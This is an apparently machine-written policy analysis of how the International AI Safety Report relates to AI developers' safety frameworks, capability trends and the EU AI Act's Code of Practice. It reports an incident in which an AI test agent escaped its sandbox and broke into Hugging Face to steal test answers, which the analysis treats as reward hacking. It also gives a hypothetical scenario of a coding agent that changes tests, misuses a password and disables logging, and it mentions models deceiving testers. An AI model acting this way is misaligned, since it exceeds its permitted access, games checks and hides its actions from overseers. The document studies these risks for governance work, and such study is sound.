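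Coding results over the year are consistent with continued or accelerating progress. If the 50% horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow from 27 hours to a working month (about 160 hours) by about September 2027. At the old rate of seven months, it would get there by mid-2028. These extrapolations cover only checkable tasks at a 50% success rate, so a month-long horizon would still fall well short of the dependable colleague in the OECD's third scenario.

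Evidence on AI research matters most for telling the third and fourth scenarios apart. METR examined Anthropic from the inside in October 2026. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the speed-up, which is what the fourth scenario predicts.

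It may also be close to what the forecasters considered unlikely. Six years of progress in two would be three times the 2018–2024 pace. METR estimates only a twofold speedup, but its starting period was already faster than the years before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress sped up around 2024, when reasoning models appeared. The faster pace would still have to last two years and extend beyond one company.

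There are good reasons not to accept the fourth scenario yet. Epoch AI's evidence for the earlier acceleration comes mostly from programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can easily use reinforcement learning. Outsiders also cannot properly examine METR's case. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Even people who saw this evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in more than one way.

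So the year's progress clearly fits the third scenario, and in mathematics and perhaps AI research it fits the fourth. Progress could slow down before 2030, but AI is already more capable than the first scenario describes, at least on tasks whose results can be checked. A government that uses that scenario as its low estimate should raise the estimate.

Anyone who borrows numbers from this chapter should also check the dates behind them. According to the key information, the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030, while the main text gives roughly 3,000-fold if the trend continues. Both figures fit growth of five times a year, the first over three years and the second over five.

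### The Hugging Face incident and loss of control

The 2026 Report says in its executive summary that current systems "lack the capabilities" to pose a risk of loss of control. Five months later, an AI agent escaped its test environment and broke into another company's computers.

OpenAI tested the cybersecurity skills of an unreleased model with its guardrails turned off. According to *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026), the agent left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected the attack and disclosed it on 16 July 2026, without knowing which model was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the agent was its own, called the incident "unprecedented", and said the two companies were dealing with the consequences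 together.

The Report defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This incident doesn't meet that definition, because the victim noticed the intrusion and the developer traced it to a particular test. The Report also uses "current systems" to mean those of late 2025, so a model that OpenAI was still testing in July 2026 can't strictly contradict the statement.

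But the incident undermines several of the reasons Bengio and colleagues gave for their judgement. They wrote that researchers had seen the relevant abilities only in rudimentary forms, in specific laboratory settings. They also thought current systems could not combine several such abilities in sequence, in real-world environments and over long periods. The OpenAI agent did at least a short version of this against a real company. The First Key Update's view that AI was weak at complete attacks without human guidance also looks dated. Bengio and colleagues' judgement might survive a fresh assessment, but it would need new arguments.

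Experts disagreed with headlines that described the agent as "rogue". Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* that Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity specialist at the University of Surrey, thought it had simply done what it was asked and found a way to cheat. He is right about the motive, but loss of control, as the Report describes it, does not require rebellion or malice. The Report calls a system misaligned if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with people's intentions, and one cause it describes is a goal that only roughly captures what the developer wanted, such as a high score on a test. Bengio and colleagues also describe "reward hacking", in which a model finds a shortcut to a good score without doing the intended task. The incident closely fits this description.

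The Report's three conditions for loss of control are also useful here. The agent had considerable capability. It had a propensity to use that capability in ways nobody intended, though perhaps only in pursuit of a test score. Its environment gave it an opportunity, partly because OpenAI had turned off the guardrails. The Report's wording covers systems that "have or can gain" the access to cause harm. The words "can gain" matter because a regulator who asked only what access a developer had granted would have missed the danger.

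The test seems to have been ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks based on real software flaws. In a paper from May, the two best models completed 157 and 120 of them. These scores measure skill at the tasks, not whether a model will stay inside the test, so they could hardly have served as a warning. This is a particularly awkward form of the evaluation gap.

The UN Scientific Panel published a brief on the incident on 21 September, two months after OpenAI's announcement. The International AI Safety Report has not covered it so far. The incident would have been a natural subject for a Key Update because it bears directly on one of the Report's main judgements.

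### Which statements last

Statements about what AI can or cannot do have aged worst. The 2026 Report lists carrying out multi-day projects independently as something AI cannot do, along with solving problems that need novel insight. A 27-hour horizon is more than three working days, so the item on multi-day projects is now wrong for some well-specified software tasks, which AI can complete half the time. The other items are avoiding false statements with very high reliability, doing useful physical work such as housework, and performing as well in languages with little online text as in English. METR's results do not cover these, and AI's success in mathematics does not show that it can now do them.

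The Report's figures for rates of change have gone out of date a little more slowly than its figures for levels. But it gave a six-year average rate when the recent trend was steeper, and giving both would have been safer.

The Report's definitions have held up well. Its distinction between losing control of a system and merely being surprised by it was useful in July, when much of the press coverage ignored it. The evidence gaps it identified also remain. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that there was little empirical understanding of what happens when AI automates AI research. METR has since made a serious attempt to find out, but most of the evidence is not public.

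The evaluation gap has probably become more important since the Report described it. METR's researchers now think the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure, and Naam's comparison suggests that models can do well on tests but much worse at work. This makes the Report more useful for interpreting new capability claims than for finding out what the latest models can do. An official writing a rule in 2027 could reasonably copy the Report's definition of loss of control, but should get the latest time horizon from METR and check which success rate it refers to.

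## How do AI developers use the Report?

Three leading American developers do not mention the International AI Safety Report in their current safety frameworks, which are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). All three companies know about the Report, since they reviewed a draft of the 2026 edition.

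They may still use the Report elsewhere, such as in the system card that accompanies a new model or in evidence to a legislature, and other developers may cite it in their frameworks. But a citation in a framework would be the clearest sign that the Report had affected a company's decisions, because that is where a developer sets out which dangers it looks for and what it will do about them.

### What the frameworks cite

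| Developer | Current version | Main outside documents it names |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | RAND's security levels, California's SB 53 |
| OpenAI | May 2026 | ISO 42001, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies, Californian and EU rules |
| Google | 3.1, April 2026 | A UK government guide to emerging safety processes, material from METR, Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks, technical reports from the Frontier Model Forum, RAND's security levels |

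Apart from the laws, most of these documents give companies practical guidance. ISO 42001 is an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation, and RAND's levels describe how well a developer would have to protect a model's weights against different kinds of thief. The International AI Safety Report summarises evidence and, as a rule, makes no recommendations. This rule helps governments with different policies to support the Report, but it probably makes the Report less useful to developers as a template for company policy.

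The Report may also inform the companies' work without being cited. OpenAI's risk assessments draw on "literature reviews", among other sources, and Google considers "relevant external research" when it identifies risks. The Report would be an obvious source for both, but neither company lists the reviews it relies on, so outsiders cannot tell whether either uses it.

### Which risks appear in both

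The 2026 Report compares the frameworks of 12 developers. Anthropic and Google have since replaced the versions it compared, and OpenAI has added a second framework alongside its older one. In the table below, the middle column shows how many of the 12 frameworks covered each of the Report's eight risks, and the last column shows which risks the three current documents cover.

| Risk in the 2026 Report | The 12 frameworks | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now |
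|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content and criminal activity | 1, in part | None |
| Influence and manipulation | 3 | OpenAI and Google, both tentatively |
| Cyberattacks | 11 | OpenAI and Google |
| Biological and chemical risks | 11 | All three |
| Reliability challenges | 1, in part | None |
| Loss of control | 9, mostly as autonomy or automated AI research | All three |
| Labour market impacts | 0 | None |
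| Risks to human autonomy | 0 | None |

The counts include a few borderline cases. The 11 for cyberattacks include Anthropic, which was then still assessing the risk, and Cohere, which listed malware as an example of malicious use. Both partial entries are also for Cohere, which mentioned child sexual exploitation and insecure code. None of the 12 companies is Chinese. Bengio and colleagues report that in December 2024, 17 Chinese companies made separate safety pledges through an industry alliance, which updated the pledges in 2025.

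The Report and the frameworks agree most on weapons and cyberattacks. They agree less than the table suggests on loss of control, because many developers treat it as a risk of automating AI research. They worry that a model that can do its developer's research could speed up progress until nobody can manage the risks. Google's framework now covers automated AI research together with misalignment, and Anthropic has a separate threshold for misaligned AI systems that are in a position to carry out sabotage.

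Of the developers compared in the 2026 Report, only Google, NVIDIA and the Emirati company G42 cover manipulation. Google still calls its threshold exploratory. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release is a better defence against influence operations than testing beforehand. This is reasonable, since a single persuasive message reveals little about a campaign that uses thousands.

The frameworks leave out labour and human autonomy, though the companies may address them elsewhere. Anthropic's policy refers readers to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts for other concerns, and Google has a wider set of AI principles. Leaving out labour is easy to defend, because no single developer can test before release whether firms across the economy will hire fewer junior staff. Leaving out human autonomy is harder to defend, because the Report's section on that risk includes emotional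 dependence on chatbots, which a company with hundreds of millions of users could study in its own product.

Some frameworks are broader than the Report. NVIDIA's and Cohere's both covered discrimination, which no longer has its own section in the 2026 Report.

### Why the overlap is weak evidence of influence

The dates are the first reason to doubt that the Report influenced these lists. Anthropic published its first policy on 19 September 2023, about six weeks before the governments at Bletchley Park agreed to support a report. Google published its first framework on 17 May 2024, the same day as the interim report. The Bletchley Declaration had already singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, so the Report and the frameworks may both have grown out of the same discussions.

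The Report also draws on information from the companies. It describes their frameworks at length and cites Anthropic's policy in its example of an if-then commitment. Its finding about the precautionary safeguards of 2025 came from the developers' own documents. OpenAI's framework now describes the same practice, explaining that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. OpenAI does not cite the Report for this, and doing so would have been partly circular because the Report's finding relied in part on OpenAI's documents.

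Timing alone can also make a policy change look like a response to the Report. Anthropic completely rewrote its policy on 24 February 2026, three weeks after the 2026 Report came out. The old version committed the company to reducing the risks from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic explains this as a response to a collective action problem, in which less careful developers would set the pace if a careful one paused. The Report also discusses competitive pressure, but the topic is so common in writing about AI companies that this is weak evidence of the Report's influence.

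A better test of the Report's effect is whether developers have fixed a weakness it identified, such as the lack of explicit quantitative limits on risk. The three current documents still have no such limits. OpenAI counts a contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident as severe harm, but sets no maximum probability for such harm. Google judges whether the remaining risk is "acceptable", and Anthropic asks for a strong argument. By this test, the Report has had little visible effect so far, though ten months is not long and the companies may have good reasons to avoid precise numbers.

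People may carry ideas between the Report and AI developers in ways that citations would not show. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, for example, informally reviewed the 2026 Report while at the Carnegie Endowment and has since joined Anthropic.

### What the Report can add to a threat model

A threat model describes how a harm could come about, including who would cause it, what they would need and which steps they would take. Developers use threat models to decide what to test. The Report can help with threat models in a few ways, even if no company says it uses the Report for this.

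Shared definitions would make companies' claims easier to compare. Documents currently define "loss of control" differently. The Report uses the term only when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. OpenAI's framework covers risks from being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, including when a model evades its developer's controls. The framework also covers autonomous conduct that would be theft or extortion if a person did it.

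The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 does not meet the Report's definition of loss of control, but it seems to fit OpenAI's much broader one fairly well. With definitions this different, a regulator who asked several developers how many losses of control they had recorded would get counts that could not be added together. A developer could fix this without adopting the Report's definition by stating how its own differs.

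The Report also gives a developer a baseline of published research. This is probably most useful to a smaller company, which may not have its own specialists in virology, cybersecurity and persuasion. A large developer usually has newer results than the Report, at least about its own models, but its staff can still use the Report to check whether they have overlooked outside research, or to compare their plans with those of the other 11 developers.

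The list of evidence gaps is perhaps the most useful part of the Report for the largest companies. One gap is how well safeguards work in practice for different communities, and the Report says that filling it would require better data on how people use AI models. Developers already hold much of that data, so they could read the gaps as a list of what outside researchers most need from them.

However, a general review cannot settle how much risk a company should accept. Bengio and colleagues report that setting thresholds is especially hard when a risk affects society widely, and the choice depends partly on how people value the benefits. A developer that described its acceptable level of risk as "in line with the International AI Safety Report" would be claiming support that the Report does not give.

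The Report also lacks facts about particular new models. Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how specific these facts have to be. The company would consider the threshold met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also consider it met if AI progress reached twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. In that case, automation would have to plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend would have to seem likely to bring further acceleration. In October 2026, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, which is uncomfortably close to the second condition. But METR used a different comparison period, and whether the condition has been met depends on internal records that the Report's writers have never seen.

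Even the thresholds can change too quickly for an annual report to stay current. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. It revised the threshold for novel weapons in May and the one for automated research in July.

### One threshold, part by part

Anthropic's first threshold concerns known types of chemical and biological weapons. It applies to AI systems that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and deploy it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The Report could support some parts of this threshold much better than others.

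- **Significant help.** The Report's evidence on uplift bears directly on this part. But Bengio and colleagues do not say how much help is significant, so Anthropic has to decide.
- **A basic technical background.** Bengio noted in the 2025 Report that studies define "novice" differently, and Anthropic can use this to pick out the studies that match its own definition. A test on people with no scientific training might miss a danger from biology graduates.
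- **Making or obtaining the weapon, then deploying it.** Much of the evidence in the Report covers only one step, such as troubleshooting laboratory work. A developer can see from this which steps its own tests need to cover, but a good result on one step does not establish that a person could complete them all.
- **Catastrophic damage.** Anthropic uses the word "catastrophic" in its plain meaning and gives no number of deaths. The Report cannot supply one, because where to draw the line is a judgement about values.

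The Report is also relevant to the safeguards that the threshold calls for. Anthropic plans to keep filters on what users ask and what the model answers, restrict exemptions to trusted users, and pay outsiders who find ways around the protections. Anthropic also recommends that any developer at this threshold make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The Report describes filters as very effective against misuse but still vulnerable to some attacks, which is a good reason to combine them with other safeguards. Only tests of Anthropic's own filters can show whether they are strong enough.

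Companies also disagree about what they are measuring. OpenAI and Google have similar thresholds, but they describe the people and the comparison differently.

| Developer | Who receives the help | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background | Not stated for this threshold |
| OpenAI | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
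| Google | Actors with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI |

For novel weapons, Anthropic's example of a baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, while the uplift studies in the Report generally use the internet alone. The choice of baseline can change the measured uplift, especially now that ordinary search engines include AI-written summaries. Participants in a study's internet group today may be getting help from AI, which would make the measured uplift smaller than it would be against OpenAI's 2021 baseline. A future edition could help developers a lot by stating the baseline beside every uplift result.

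### Do the Seoul commitments and state laws give developers a reason to read it?

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 developers from several countries promised to publish Frontier AI Safety Frameworks for their most capable models and to adopt risk management practices throughout development and deployment. The interim report came out for the same summit, and the companies had a practical reason to read its survey of the research because they now had frameworks to write. But the commitments were voluntary, and a company with enough experts could write its framework without reading the Report.

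Laws have had a clearer effect on the documents. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to a summary by Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, developers must also publish a transparency report before deploying a powerful new model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They can be fined if they break the commitments in their frameworks.

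Anthropic and OpenAI each now keep a legal compliance document alongside an older voluntary policy, and the compliance document covers more risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Its governance framework, which OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and EU requirements, adds harmful manipulation and a broader concept of loss of control. Anthropic's voluntary policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, but Anthropic covers them in a separate framework for SB 53. Legal duties therefore explain the recent additions to these lists much better than the Report does.

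SB 53 does have an intellectual connection to the Report. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing the law, presents it as a response to the evidence dilemma. On this reading, companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and the government checks their claims, which produces information for later policy. The guide's lead writer, Scott Singer, and its co-author Stephen Clare both wrote for the 2026 Report, so the shared vocabulary is unsurprising. It does not show that any developer follows the Report.

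New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and adds similar duties, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A developer preparing for both laws could use the Report to check that it has not missed a well-known risk. The company would find it harder to argue that a harm was unforeseeable if a widely read international report had described it a year earlier.

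The same laws may discourage a company from citing the Report in its framework. A developer that can be fined for breaking its own commitments has a reason to promise only what it is sure it can deliver, and its lawyers may see little benefit in tying the framework to a document that changes every year. Regulators could change this incentive. Ziosi notes that California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be. If the state asked developers to explain why they had left out any of the Report's eight risks, every large developer would have to consult the Report, and most would have to write about labour and human autonomy for the first time.

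## How does the EU AI Office draw on the Report?

The clearest documented link between the International AI Safety Report and the EU's rules is in a December 2024 draft of the EU's Code of Practice. The draft named the interim report as one of several international documents its writers had considered when choosing the risks that every provider must assess. The final Code does not mention the Report in its chapter on the most capable models. The Report and the Code have several authors in common and cover similar risks, but neither fact shows that the AI Office relies on the Report.

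### What the Act and the Code require

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. In the Act and the Code, this term means a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models, which is not what the Report means by it. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. Article 55, which the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) quotes, gives the providers four duties:

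- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate its systemic risks
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks

The Code of Practice explains how a company can meet these duties. It came out on 10 July 2025 and is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed all of it, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk. Meta is not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show this another way.

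*Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a law article, says that a company that complies with the Code is presumed to meet the Act's requirements. But the Code itself states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

Under the chapter, a provider identifies the systemic risks from its model, analyses each one, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It explains all this to the AI Office in a Model Report, normally by the time it releases the model.

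### The citation in the second draft

| Version | Date | Risks every provider must assess | Does the risk list refer to the Report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | Cyber offence, CBRN weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, discrimination | No |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | Cyber offence, CBRN weapons, manipulation, illegal discrimination, loss of human oversight | Yes, to the interim report |
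| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation | No |

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) lists ten considerations used to choose the five risks. One is "coverage", meaning that major international frameworks and guidance sufficiently recognise the risk. The draft gives four examples: the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers, the Report's interim edition, an interim report by a UN advisory body, and an OECD paper on future AI risks.

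The Report was one of four examples under one of ten considerations. The writers did not explain which risk, if any, was included because of the Report, and all five risks would probably have passed the coverage test without it. They could not have used the 2025 Report, which came out six weeks later.

The final chapter in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has no coverage test, and the citation may have been dropped only because the test was. Appendix 1.4 instead states generally that the choice of risks takes "international approaches" into account. The Code does name outside work elsewhere, mentioning a RAND report on protecting model weights as an example of useful guidance, much as the developers do in their own frameworks.

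For "international approaches", Appendix 1.4 of the Code refers to recital 110 of the AI Act, which covers CBRN weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, problems of control and disinformation. The European Parliament approved the text of the Act in March 2024, two months before the interim report came out. A legal source for most of the Code's list of risks was therefore available before the Report.

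The Code's treatment of discrimination is further evidence that its writers did not simply follow the Report. The 2025 Report, published in January, had a full section on bias. In March, the Code's third draft left discrimination off its list of selected risks. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that recital 110 mentions both discrimination and privacy. The Ada Lovelace Institute noted that the range of risks had narrowed since the first draft. The Report dropped its section on bias almost a year later, so if either document influenced the other on this point, the Code more likely influenced the Report.

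### Where the Report could still come in

The chapter by Samwald and colleagues allows for outside evidence in several places, most strongly in Measure 2.1, on identifying risks. When a provider lists possible systemic risks, it must take into account relevant information from the AI Office, the EU's Scientific Panel of Independent Experts, and other initiatives the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose. The chapter gives the International Network of AI Safety Institutes as an example of such an initiative. The AI Office itself belongs to this network, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

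If the AI Office endorsed the Report under this measure, every signatory would have to consider the Report's findings when identifying risks. The chapter itself does not endorse the Report. The Office also has a simpler option, because signatories must consider information it sends them even without an endorsement. For instance, it could send them the Report's section on loss of control and ask them to take it into account.

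The EU's AI Act created a scientific panel to advise the AI Office. It is separate from the Expert Advisory Panel that comments on the Report, and from the UN Scientific Panel. Under Article 90, the EU panel can send the Office a formal alert if it suspects that a particular model poses a concrete risk in the EU. It could cite the Report as background, but it would need evidence about the model itself, which a general review rarely contains.

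Measure 3.1 is the most natural place for a provider to use the Report. It requires the provider to gather "model-independent information" about each risk, meaning research and data that are not about one specific model. The chapter suggests eight methods, including literature reviews, studies of past incidents, forecasts of general trends and interviews with experts. The Report is itself a literature review. The provider must then use this information to design its tests and estimate the risk, so a finding from the Report could affect which tests it runs. But the methods are only suggestions, and a provider could meet the measure without using the Report.

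Outsiders would have trouble finding out whether companies cite the Report in the full Model Reports they send to the AI Office. Companies need to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

The chapter also relies heavily on two standards, "best practice" and "state of the art". Samwald and colleagues define best practice as what providers accept as the best ways to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The 2026 Report's comparison of 12 developers' frameworks is useful evidence of this, and more independent than a company's own description of its rivals' practices. The state of the art goes beyond best practice, to the forefront of research, governance and technology. An annual report can't define the state of the art for long, because the evidence it uses soon becomes dated. The 2026 Report uses evidence published before December 2025,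 so a provider that relied on it alone would miss later work.

Recital (g) deals with precaution, especially where scientific data are too scarce or too poor for a complete assessment. This resembles the evidence dilemma, but the Code favours precaution. Signatories accept that they should consider risks that have not yet appeared, taking into account how quickly people are adopting AI and where research is heading. The principle did not come from the Report. The Code's second draft referred to the EU treaty article on environmental policy, which has contained the precautionary principle for decades.

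The Report's trends and scenarios are useful for this kind of extrapolation, but they need to be used with some care. A provider that copied the 2026 Report's seven-month doubling time for software tasks would have expected much slower progress than METR has since measured.

### The authors in common

Nine independent experts appointed by the AI Office wrote the Safety and Security chapter, and at least four of them have also worked on the Report. Bengio chaired the working group on technical safeguards, and Daniel Privitera, one of his vice-chairs, helped write the interim report. Marietje Schaake, who chaired the group on governance, and Markus Anderljung, one of the vice-chairs, also worked on both the chapter and the Report. Rishi Bommasani, who also helped write the Report, was a vice-chair of the group on transparency and copyright.

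The two projects also overlapped. Work on the Code began in October 2024, and the team finished writing the 2025 Report on 5 December, so for about two months Bengio was leading the Report and helping to lead the Code. He and the others could hardly have kept what they learned from one out of the other, so the Code's writers probably knew the Report's evidence very well.

The overlap does not show that the Report determined what is in the Code. A different working group, under Matthias Samwald, was mainly responsible for risk assessment, including the choice of risks. Hundreds of people also took part in the process, and the first two drafts drew 354 and 336 written responses, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The writers held workshops with the providers and met representatives of the member states and the European Parliament.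 A provision could have come from any of these sources, or from the Act itself.

It shows even less about the AI Office, because the experts wrote the text independently, even though the Office chose them. The Office's most direct connection to the Report is the adviser who sits on the Expert Advisory Panel as the EU's nominee. Through this adviser, the Office can influence the Report and learn from it before publication, but it has no obligation to use the Report.

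The shared authorship also means that when the Report and the Code agree on something, some of the same people may have contributed to both. A reader might mistake this for two independent groups reaching the same conclusion. If the AI Office cited the Report to defend a requirement in the Code, a company challenging that requirement could fairly point out the overlap.

### Do the Code and the Report mean the same risks?

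| Specified risk in the Code | Nearest entry in the 2026 Report | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN: enabling attacks or accidents | Biological and chemical risks, under malicious use | The Code adds radiological and nuclear risks, and accidents |
| Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Loss of control: AI operates outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | The Code does not require that control be so hard to regain |
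| Cyber offence: enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks | Cyberattacks, under malicious use | The Report also considers smaller attacks |
| Harmful manipulation: enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour | Influence and manipulation, under malicious use | The Code specifies the targets, either large populations or high-stakes decision-makers |

The Code's and the Report's definitions are closest on biological and chemical weapons. Under the Code, a model poses this risk if, for example, it significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors, and the uplift studies in the Report try to measure this effect. But a provider would need other sources on nuclear and radiological weapons. The Report also has little evidence on accidents, such as a well-meaning student following a model's advice and releasing a pathogen by mistake.

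The difference matters most for loss of control. The 2026 Report judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for it, but a provider could not cite that judgement to dismiss the risk under the Code. A model could become hard to direct or shut down long before the situation met the Report's stricter definition of loss of control. In any case, the Code requires the provider to assess all four specified risks, however unlikely it thinks they are.

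OpenAI's governance framework defines loss of control in almost the same words as the Code. OpenAI wrote the framework partly to meet EU requirements, so the definition almost certainly comes from the Code. No comparable evidence links the Code's definitions to the Report's.

The Report's treatment of manipulation has moved closer to the Code's. The 2025 Report covered the "manipulation of public opinion", while the 2026 Report uses the broader heading "influence and manipulation", which better fits the Code's concern with individual decision-makers. This could be a coincidence, since research on persuasive chatbots grew quickly between the two reports.

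Besides the four specified risks, providers must look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The examples in Appendix 1.1 include discrimination, privacy, the environment, economic security, public mental health and concentration of power. A risk makes the final list only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, could spread widely and would have a significant impact on the EU market. A provider looking for a summary of the evidence on discrimination, privacy or the environment should start with the 2025 Report.

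### A worked example: writing a loss-of-control scenario

Under Measure 2.2, a provider must develop scenarios that describe how each systemic risk it has identified might lead to harm. The chapter lets the provider choose an appropriate number of scenarios and level of detail.

Suppose a company plans to release a coding agent that will work inside its customers' networks. Its staff could begin with the Report's three conditions for loss of control: a capability to undermine control, a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and an environment that provides the opportunity. The Report's section is easy to use because the Code divides the sources of risk in nearly the same way, into capabilities, propensities, and "affordances" such as access to tools. The 2026 Report cannot have been the source of this division, which was already in the Code's first draft of November 2024.

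The staff might write a scenario in which a customer tells the agent to get a failing program through its tests by morning. The agent finds a stored password, uses it to change the tests, and turns off the log that would have recorded this. It does the same in other projects over several weeks. When an engineer notices, the customer can switch the agent off but no longer knows which of its programs to trust.

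The Report supports each step of this story to some extent, but the company still has most of the work to do.

| Part of the assessment | What the Report offers | What the company must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Experiments in which models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism | Tests of its own model, including a version with few or no safeguards |
| Propensity | An explanation of reward hacking | How often its model does this in realistic work |
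| Opportunity | Questions about access, permissions and how critical the surrounding systems are | The permissions its customers will actually grant |
| Probability and severity | No probability for loss of control | An estimate of both |
| Acceptable risk | No threshold | Measurable tiers, a safety margin and reasons for them |

Testing is the hardest part, because the agent might behave well only when it recognises a test. Samwald and colleagues require providers to minimise the chance that a model deceives its testers, and to ensure the results also hold outside the test. They suggest at least 20 working days for most evaluations. In most cases, the provider must also bring in qualified external evaluators, who may try things its own staff did not think of.

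The chapter lets a company describe the risk with a verbal rating such as "moderate", or with a table that combines a rough probability with a rough level of harm, instead of a number. This is realistic, given how little anyone knows about the probability of losing control of an AI system, but it makes companies' estimates hard to compare. It also means the Code does not supply the numerical risk limits that developers' frameworks lack.

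The company has to define tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not yet reached, and estimate when one of its models will reach it. It could start from the Report's forecasts but would need newer data. METR based its template for the whole document, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), mainly on the Code and secondarily on a comparison of developers' existing policies.

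An official at the AI Office could use the same section of the Report to check the company's scenarios. If they all involved a model that openly refused orders, the official could ask why none involved a model that hid what it was doing, since published experiments have shown such behaviour. The Report makes this omission easy to spot, and the official could raise it without treating the Report as an authority.

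### The Signatory Taskforce and enforcement

The companies that signed the Code have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply it consistently. Its third meeting, in March 2026, covered forecasts of when models might reach higher levels of capability and how to identify harmful manipulation scenarios, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. The 2026 Report, published the month before, has material on both subjects and would have been useful background. But the topics follow directly from the Code, so their overlap with the Report is not evidence that the Taskforce used it.

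At the fourth Signatory Taskforce meeting, on 17 July, the AI Office explained how data on the use of a model after release can improve risk assessments (CADE, *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, 2026). Bengio and colleagues had said that researchers needed better data on how people use AI. The Office is much better placed than researchers to get this data because it can ask the companies directly.

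The participants also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, under which a company may consider going ahead with a more capable model because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe one. The AI Office insisted that companies use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The Report describes the competitive pressure behind such clauses but makes no recommendations, so the Office could not have taken these conditions from it.

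The duties have applied since August 2025, and providers of models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists the Code's four specified risks and adds threats to fundamental rights, which suggests that the Office sees its job as broader than those four risks.

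The Hugging Face attack took place shortly before these powers began. The Code gives a signatory five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office after learning that its model was involved. Other companies with similar models can also be obliged to reassess their own frameworks if a serious incident suggests that their models' risks may no longer be acceptable. Lessons from an incident can therefore spread within weeks under the Code, while the Report has not yet covered the Hugging Face attack.

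If the AI Office ever fines a company for a poor risk assessment, it could use the Report to help show that a danger was widely known. The Report would be weaker evidence that the company's model was dangerous. The company could reply that no government has approved the Report's text, or that newer research contradicts it. The Office would have a stronger case if it relied on the original studies and the company's own Model Report.

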